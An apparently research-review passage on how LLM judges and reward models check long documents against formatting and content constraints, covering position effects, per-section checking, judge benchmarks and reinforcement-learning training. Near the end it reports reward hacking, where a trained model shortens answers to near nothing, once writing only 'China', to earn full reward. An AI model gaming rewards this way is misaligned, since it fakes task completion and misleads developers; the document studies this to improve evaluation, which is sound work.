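In other studies, position is harder to separate from difficulty. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), He, Gu and colleagues planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. The errors ranged from impossible dates, such as February 30, to clauses that contradict each other. GPT-4o wrote the errors and five experts checked them. The tested models received a document and a list of 15 error types, and had to quote each faulty sentence and name the type of error.

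To study position, He and colleagues divided each document into three parts. The table shows five of the nine models in this comparison. GPT-4o was not one of the nine.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 9.32 | 12.01 | 16.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 |

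They conclude that models find errors most easily at the end and least easily in the middle. The evidence is stronger for the claim about the end. Seven of the nine models did best there, though one of them by only 0.01. The nine models averaged 7.1 at the beginning, 6.5 in the middle and 10.4 at the end, so the middle was barely worse than the beginning.

The scores have no stated unit, and they can't be simple detection rates for the full set of errors. Qwen3-14B found 37.5% of all the errors in the main test, which would be impossible if it had found at most 22.67% in each third. The table is therefore better evidence for how the three parts rank than for the size of the differences between them.

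He and colleagues compare the pattern to people's tendency to remember the first and last items in a list best. But the kinds of error may also differ between parts of a document. On a scale that combines missed errors and false alarms, Qwen3-14B scored 70.5% for impossible dates and 2.1% for ambiguous wording. If notices tend to end with deadlines and telephone numbers, the last third will contain more of the errors that are easy to detect. Some errors have no single position because they consist of two conflicting statements, sometimes far apart.

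*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 models could tell a faulty step from its corrected version. The steps came from a model's answers to questions that required tools such as web search or a calculator, and human annotators corrected the faulty ones. Counting ties as half, the judges averaged 67.5%. The hardest steps were those between 60% and 80% of the way through the sequence, where most, if not all, of the judges struggled. The failed report's first bullets also appear in that range.

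However, Nath and colleagues counted failures in each part of the sequence and did not divide them by the number of decisions there. If annotators corrected more steps between 60% and 80%, failures would cluster there even with judges who were equally good throughout. Short sequences also skew the counts. With three steps, the positions are 33%, 67% and 100%, so one step falls between 60% and 80% and none falls in the first fifth. The verified solution had four steps or fewer for 199 of the questions.

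Nath and colleagues think the steps in this range are harder because a model often has to combine earlier results into the input for its next tool. This explanation is plausible, and such difficulty would have little to do with overlooking part of a text. The judges were choosing between two versions of the same step, so they didn't have to search for the faulty step.

### Finding an error and counting it

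A judge may find an error and still barely lower its score. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) separates finding an error from penalizing it. In a typical needle test, a model has to find something hidden in a long text. In this study, the judge is given both the altered text and a reference, and scores how well the meaning is preserved. The researchers then measure how the change's effect on the score depends on its position and the surrounding text.

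Position can also affect a verdict when the inserted text is irrelevant to it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had six judges decide whether short answers to factual questions were correct, and let them read the reasoning that had led to each answer. They inserted four sentences of general knowledge at the beginning or end of this reasoning, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days. In another version, the sentences were false; for example, 365 days became 100. Only 44.8% of the answers were correct. The table shows what share each judge accepted.

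| Judge | Nothing inserted | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

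All six judges accepted fewer answers when the false sentences came first than when they came last, though for Llama the difference was tiny. But true sentences had the same effect. With Qwen3-8B, true sentences at the start lowered acceptance by 30 points, and making them false lowered it by only another 13. With Qwen3-14B, making the sentences false lowered acceptance by 5 points at the start and 14 at the end. The judges seem to have reacted mainly to the interruption, so the results don't show that they detect false statements better at the beginning.

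Tu and colleagues compare the judges to people, who may distrust a whole argument if it starts with a mistake. That distrust makes some sense for reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones. The effect may be weaker for formatting violations, since a forbidden bulleted list in section 2 of a report doesn't make section 3 wrong. The judges also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, whereas many current judges can reason before they answer.

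These results need not conflict, even for the same model, because the tasks differed. In *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4o compared two texts that differed in one sentence, and it was better at catching planted errors at either end of a response than in the middle. In the reasoning test, it judged an answer that the inserted sentences had nothing to do with, and sentences at the start of a chain of reasoning influenced it more than sentences at the end. Even *Long-form RewardBench* doesn't measure detection alone, because a model reliably prefers the correct text only if it notices the error and gives it some weight.

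### A test with broken rules

None of these five tests involves a broken formatting or style rule. A judge can recognize a harmful phrase without knowing what the user asked for, but a bulleted list is a violation only if the prompt forbids it. A list in section 40 is much further from the ban than a list in section 2 if the judge reads the prompt before the report, but closer if the judge reads the ban again afterward. No published test seems to place the same violation at different points in a long response.

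Such a test could use a version of the example report whose sections can appear in any order, such as forty town profiles. Researchers would start with 200 reports without bullets. In each, they would reformat one profile as a bulleted list without changing its words and place it in section 2, 8, 14, 20, 26, 32 or 38. Moving the same profile, instead of altering a different one each time, would keep the violation itself equally hard to recognize.

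The researchers would also have to make sure that the change broke no other rule. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that assess individual constraints, is a useful example. It uses a language model to rewrite responses while preserving whether each constraint is met, partly met or broken. In the proposed test, code could check the bullets, headings and word count.

Each judge would do three tasks in separate calls, which test how much the list counts, whether the judge can find it and whether it can recognize it:

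- Score the complete report from 1 to 10, given the user's prompt with the ban.
- Decide whether the complete report contains a bulleted list and, if so, quote its first line.
- Answer the same question about the altered section alone.

The unaltered reports would provide a baseline for the scores and reveal false alarms. For a reward model that only produces scores, they would provide only the baseline.

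If judges found the list less often the later it appeared, the common assumption would be right for this rule. If they found it least often in section 20, the list would be hardest to detect in the middle. If they found it equally often everywhere but took fewer points off for later lists, position would affect only how heavily they penalized it. If neither detection nor the penalty changed with position, researchers would need another explanation for the missed bullets.

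With 200 reports per position, a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The two tasks that use the complete report would each take about 1,600 calls per judge, including the unaltered reports. Showing the altered section alone would take only 200 calls, because that section is the same at every position. A second set of reports with twenty sections would help separate the effects of distance from the start and distance from the end. Section 14 is equally far from the start in both sets, but six sections follow it in the short reports and 26 in the long ones. Researchers could also place the ban before or after the report to measure how the distance between the ban and the list affects detection.

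Bulleted lists are easy to see, so the researchers should repeat the test with a casual sentence in a formal report and with a missing section summary. They should also test lists in ten consecutive sections, as in the failed report, because a judge that misses one list in section 32 might still detect ten.

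## Checking every part, and training on such checks

A judge that reads each section separately can't miss a list just because it comes late in the report. It also has about 200 words to search at a time instead of 8,000. Before the checking starts, someone has to decide which text each rule covers.

### The example report, rule by rule

The table shows how a developer could check the six constraints of the forty-section report, and what the checks would find in the failed version.

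| Constraint | Text to check | Method | Failed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty sections | Whole report | Code counts the headings | Passes |
| 7,200 to 8,800 words | Whole report | Code counts the words | Passes |
| No bulleted lists | Every line | Code looks for bullet marks | Breaks the rule in sections 31–40 |
| A table in every fifth section | Sections 5, 10, …, 40 | Code looks for a table in each | Passes |
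| A section titled "Limitations" | Headings, then the text below | Code finds the heading and at least one sentence under it | Has no such heading |
| A one-sentence summary at the end of each section | Each section separately | Code extracts the section and its last sentence, and a judge decides | Breaks the rule in sections 34–40 |

Only the last constraint needs a judge, in 40 separate calls that each contain one section, its last sentence and one question.

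A judge that reports a breach should also quote the words it flags, so that code can check that they occur in the section. This check catches reports based on invented text, but not misjudgments of real text. If a summary is missing, the judge can't quote it and would instead quote the sentence that appears where the summary should be. For the missing "Limitations" section, the evidence is the list of headings that the code found.

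The checks produce a list of breaches with section numbers, so the developer can have the model rewrite only sections 31 to 40, about 2,000 words, instead of the whole report. The developer then has to run all the checks again, because a repair can break another rule. For example, the model might add a "Limitations" section at the end, giving the report 41 sections instead of the required 40.

### Averages and single breaches

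The developer also needs a rule for combining these verdicts into one result. One way is to score each constraint by the share of places where the report followed it, then average the scores. The failed report would get 1 each for the number of sections, length and tables, 0.825 for summaries, 0.75 for bullets and 0 for "Limitations", for an average of 0.76. A report whose only violation is one bullet in section 40 would average 0.996. If any violation counts as a failure, both reports fail.

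The average share of constraints met is useful for comparing two imperfect reports, while the stricter rule, which requires every constraint to be met, shows whether the user got what they asked for. The choice can change which model looks better. In Vasileva's tests of short texts, Llama 3.1 405B ranked sixth of 15 models by the share of individual constraints it met (46.4%), but twelfth by the share of prompts with every constraint met (12.4%).

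The stricter rule also magnifies the effect of a judge's false alarms. When shown only the relevant passage, Gemma 4 31B wrongly rejected 2.6% of the valid responses in the LIFT-Bench study. If it made independent errors at that rate on the summaries, it would reject at least one section in 66% of flawless reports. But it would reject only about one section per flawless report on average, so a person could review the rejections by reading about 200 words per report.

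Reviewing the judge's rejections doesn't reveal the breaches it misses. At its miss rate in that study, Gemma would miss a single missing summary more than half the time. If its errors were independent, though, it would almost certainly catch at least one of the seven missing from the failed report.

### Rules that cannot be split up

Some requirements concern how sections relate, so a judge can't detect a breach by reading one passage alone. For example, a paragraph in section 35 may be fine on its own but repeat section 8. A judge could compare every pair of sections, which takes 780 comparisons for forty sections. Code can find repeated phrases much faster, but it can't find the same point made in different words. It takes less work to have a model list the main claims of each section and then compare the lists, though this can miss repetition in details that the lists leave out.

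A consistent tone is easier to check in parts if the developer fixes a standard, such as section 1 or a short sample of the required style, and the judge compares each section with it. A judge that compares each section only with the one before it can miss a large change in tone that builds up over forty sections in steps too small to notice.

The number of calls is a poor guide to their cost. Suppose each question adds 150 tokens to the text:

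- One call with the whole report uses about 11,000 tokens.
- Forty calls with one section each use about 17,000.
- Forty calls with the whole report each use about 430,000.
- Comparing all 780 pairs of sections uses about 530,000.

Checking the summaries section by section therefore takes little more reading than going through the report once, while comparing every pair takes nearly fifty times as much as a single read-through.

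### Verdicts on one constraint at a time

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well judges decide whether a response meets a single constraint. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models. They checked constraints with existing test scripts where available. For the rest, two people labeled each response and a third made spot checks. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints.

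For each response, a judge got the list of constraints and decided whether the response met each one. Wen and colleagues used F1 to measure how well a judge detected violations. F1 combines the share of real violations that the judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. If both shares are 68%, F1 is 0.68.

They also tested whether judges could rank several responses to the same instruction. One response counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. They scored the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge's order is fully correct and about 0 when it is random. In one version, the ranking came from the verdicts on individual constraints. In the other, the judge compared whole responses in pairs without the list of constraints.

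| Judge | F1 on violations | Ranking from single verdicts | Ranking from overall comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |

Every judge tested both ways ranked responses better when it assessed the constraints one by one than when it gave an overall score, and the weaker judges improved most. The best specialized reward model, which gives only an overall score, reached 0.133. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

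Judges did best on rules about numbers and format and worst on style and on whether a response suits a situation. This supports the division of labor in the example, but it also means code can replace judges mainly where they are already strongest. Responses from stronger models were also harder for judges to assess. This matters for late violations because a report with thirty clean sections resembles the work of a strong model.

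When GLM-4.6 judged each constraint five times and the majority decided, its ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.484, and more votes did not raise it further. Turning off the model's reasoning lowered the score to 0.284.

In *MCJudgeBench*, people marked each of 653 constraints from 141 instructions as met, partly met or broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge, at 85.8%, but a judge that always approved would have scored 85.0% because the responses fully met 555 of the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning was only 82.8% accurate but had the best score when all three labels counted equally. Judges often marked partly met constraints as fully met, so a developer who wants any breach to count as a failure should specify in advance whether partly meeting a constraint is a breach.

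The judges were also inconsistent. Over five identical requests, GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 14.7% of the constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning did so on 5.2%. Reordering or reformatting the prompt changed between 3% and 11% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

Neither benchmark fully tests the procedure above. Both split the question into single constraints but still give the judge the whole response. The instructions in *MCJudgeBench* average 102 words, and many ask for a response of a few sentences. Wen and colleagues' main results don't separate long responses from short ones.

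### When the code is wrong

Code makes mistakes too, and it makes the same one every time. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine samples of responses that her code had narrowly failed, then reviewed each disagreement by hand. The audit found several faults:

- Models had to put their answer between two tags. Some mentioned the tags before giving the answer, and the code took the first pair instead of the last. This affected at least 7,581 scored rows.
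- The code that split text into sentences treated tables, lists and structured data as prose. Among near misses on rules about sentence order, 33% to 59% of the failures were false.
- On one type of logic puzzle, the code misread answers with more than one block of data. It wrongly failed 1,051 of them. Without this fault, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on these puzzles would have been 59% instead of 15%.
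- The code failed to read some numbered lists, so about 27% of the sampled failures on one ordering task were false.

Vasileva fixed the first three faults and rescored the answers before her final analysis, but left the fourth. If each row is one check, the tag fault affected about 2% of the benchmark's roughly 370,000 checks.

The second fault could easily occur in the example report. If section 10 ends with its required table, code that looks for the last sentence may send the judge the contents of a table cell. The developer has to decide whether the summary can come just above the table and write the extraction code to match.

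Auditing only the failures misses any violations that the checking code passed. When Vasileva also examined passing responses, she found that 82.4% of those that passed the check for code blocks had empty blocks. Her published description of the check requires the blocks to have content, so the code evidently didn't match the description. Developers should therefore examine samples of both passes and failures.

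### Choosing among several reports

A checker's mistakes matter more when its scores decide which text a user sees. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. If a report with no violations and a report with forbidden bullets in section 31 both score 9, the software may keep the one with the bullets.

Suppose a rule forbids bullets and 45% of a model's reports comply, as happens when each of forty sections has a 2% chance of breaking the rule. Software checks the reports and picks one at random from those that pass, or from all of them if none pass. The table shows how often the chosen report has no bullets, assuming that the reports are independent and that every report without bullets passes the check.

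| Reports written | Checker finds every breach | Checker misses half of the bad reports | Checker never finds a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% | 45% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 62% | 45% |

With the middle checker, writing sixteen reports instead of four gains almost nothing. Some bad reports always pass it, and a larger pool contains more of them. If the score also rewards some quality that bulleted reports tend to have, choosing by score could be worse than choosing at random.

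Wen and colleagues had judges choose from eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. Judges that had done well on Wen and colleagues' benchmark generally chose responses that met more constraints. This link was stronger for their benchmark than for the older ones they compared.

In practice, extra attempts help less than the table suggests because they aren't independent. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint, which is equivalent to selecting among the attempts with a perfect checker. The largest gain was 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 that independent attempts would have produced. The texts almost always differed but repeated the same failures.

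Asking a model to check and revise its own answer also had uneven effects. The share of prompts with every constraint met rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. The models had to find their own mistakes, so a list of broken constraints from a separate checker might help more.

### One reward for forty sections

Checks that miss late violations also affect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Goldstein and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. If a report that follows a no-bullets rule gets the same reward as one that breaks it near the end, training doesn't favor the first. If the report with bullets gets a higher reward for being more thorough, training makes its bullets more probable too.

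Even a correct reward doesn't show the model where it went wrong. Suppose a clean report earns 1 and a report with bullets in sections 31 to 40 earns 0.75. Training then makes the whole second report less probable, including its thirty clean sections. Over many reports this partly evens out, because clean sections also appear in high-reward reports, while the bullets consistently appear in low-reward ones. But each example is more than 10,000 tokens long, so learning this way is slow and takes a lot of compute.

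An all-or-nothing reward can leave even less to learn from. If a model has a 10% chance of using bullets in each section, only 1.5% of its forty-section reports will have no bullets. With 16 reports per prompt, 79% of the groups would contain no bullet-free report. All the reports in such a group would get the same reward, so the algorithm would learn nothing from them. Averaging the reward over sections would still score a report with one list higher than a report with ten.

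One late breach changes the average very little, so any variation in a judge's verdicts may be larger than the penalty. In *MCJudgeBench*, two runs of GPT-5.2 with reasoning disagreed on 7.4% of constraints on average. At that rate, two scorings of the same text on 20 constraints would differ on one or two of them, which could change the score as much as a real violation.

A reward for each section would be more precise, because training could lower the probability of section 31 without penalizing section 5. It would still be imperfect. If the list in section 31 leads the model to write more lists, the reward for section 31 wouldn't account for them. Missing sections would also need a reward of zero, or the model could improve its average by leaving out difficult sections.

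### LIFT-Train and IFTrain

Goldstein and colleagues tested how the choice of checks affects training. *LIFT-Train* contains 34,258 document-writing tasks generated by the same software as LIFT-Bench, but on different topics. The reward is the LIFT-Bench score, 90% of which depends on constraints such as what each section must discuss. The checks are scoped to parts of the document, but the model receives a single reward for the whole document.

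They compared it with IFTrain, the training set that Pyatkin and colleagues published with IFBench. In this comparison, a response to an IFTrain prompt received a reward of 1 if it passed every code check and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not it did the task. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, before training and after 180 steps on each set.

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
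|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Each training set mostly improved scores on the benchmarks it resembles. AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts with expert-written criteria, and ComplexBench are better tests of general improvement. LIFT-Train raised scores slightly on both, while IFTrain lowered them slightly. Changes of one or two points on tests of this size could easily be due to chance.

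The large gain on LIFT-Bench also calls for caution. On the same average over ten splits, the trained model is about level with Claude Fable 5, at 0.83, although a model of this size is far weaker overall. Its training used the same kind of task and the same scoring procedure, including the same judge. Since that judge misses many violations, some of the gain may come from learning what it accepts.

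There is much stronger evidence of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task. During IFTrain training, the median response to test prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390. By step 390, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution and allowed no word to appear more than four times. The model responded with only the word "China" and earned the full reward.

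A model trained only on prohibitions can comply most easily by writing less. A reward for obeying prohibitions throughout a long text must therefore also require a certain length or content, or it will encourage the model to stop early.

With LIFT-Train, the median response stayed at several hundred words, and no response was both short and highly rewarded. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to the content requirements, and argue that a document that met only the formatting rules would earn almost nothing. Their formula doesn't guarantee this, because code-checked rules, such as those on keywords and language, make up about half of the 90%. A text with the right headings and words but no substance could still earn around half of the reward.

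The comparison also changes several things at once. IFTrain's prompts come from real conversations, while LIFT-Train asks for documents, some with an outline that a model can hardly fill in with fewer than 30 words. LIFT-Train's reward also gives partial credit, while IFTrain's does not. Goldstein and colleagues addressed the difference in format by training on only the tasks without outlines, and responses still didn't collapse. They could isolate the effect of the content checks by removing only those checks from LIFT-Train.

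In another experiment, Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a larger model, on different data mixtures to test whether practice with rules for single sections carries over to rules for the whole text.

| Training tasks | Score on tasks with outlines | Score on tasks with global constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691 | 0.604 |
| Only global constraints | 0.798 | Not stated |
| Only outlines | Not stated | 0.805 |
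| Both | 0.919 | 0.896 |

Training only on outlined tasks improved performance on global constraints about two thirds as much as training on the mixture did. Training only on global constraints improved performance on outlined tasks about half as much as the mixture did. Presenting the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

### Training on length, and on late violations

The training of LongWriter-Zero, the model for very long texts, combined rewards for length, quality and format. The length reward counters the kind of collapse seen with IFTrain, because a one-word response can't earn it. Developers can also use the separate scores to see whether quality falls as texts get longer. But the combined reward is a single number for the finished text.

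No published study seems to measure late violations before and after training. Goldstein and colleagues don't break down their training results by section order. Such a breakdown would show whether training helps equally throughout a document of about 500 words. Testing whether it prevents bullets in section 31 would require comparing reports of thousands of words that the model wrote before and after training.
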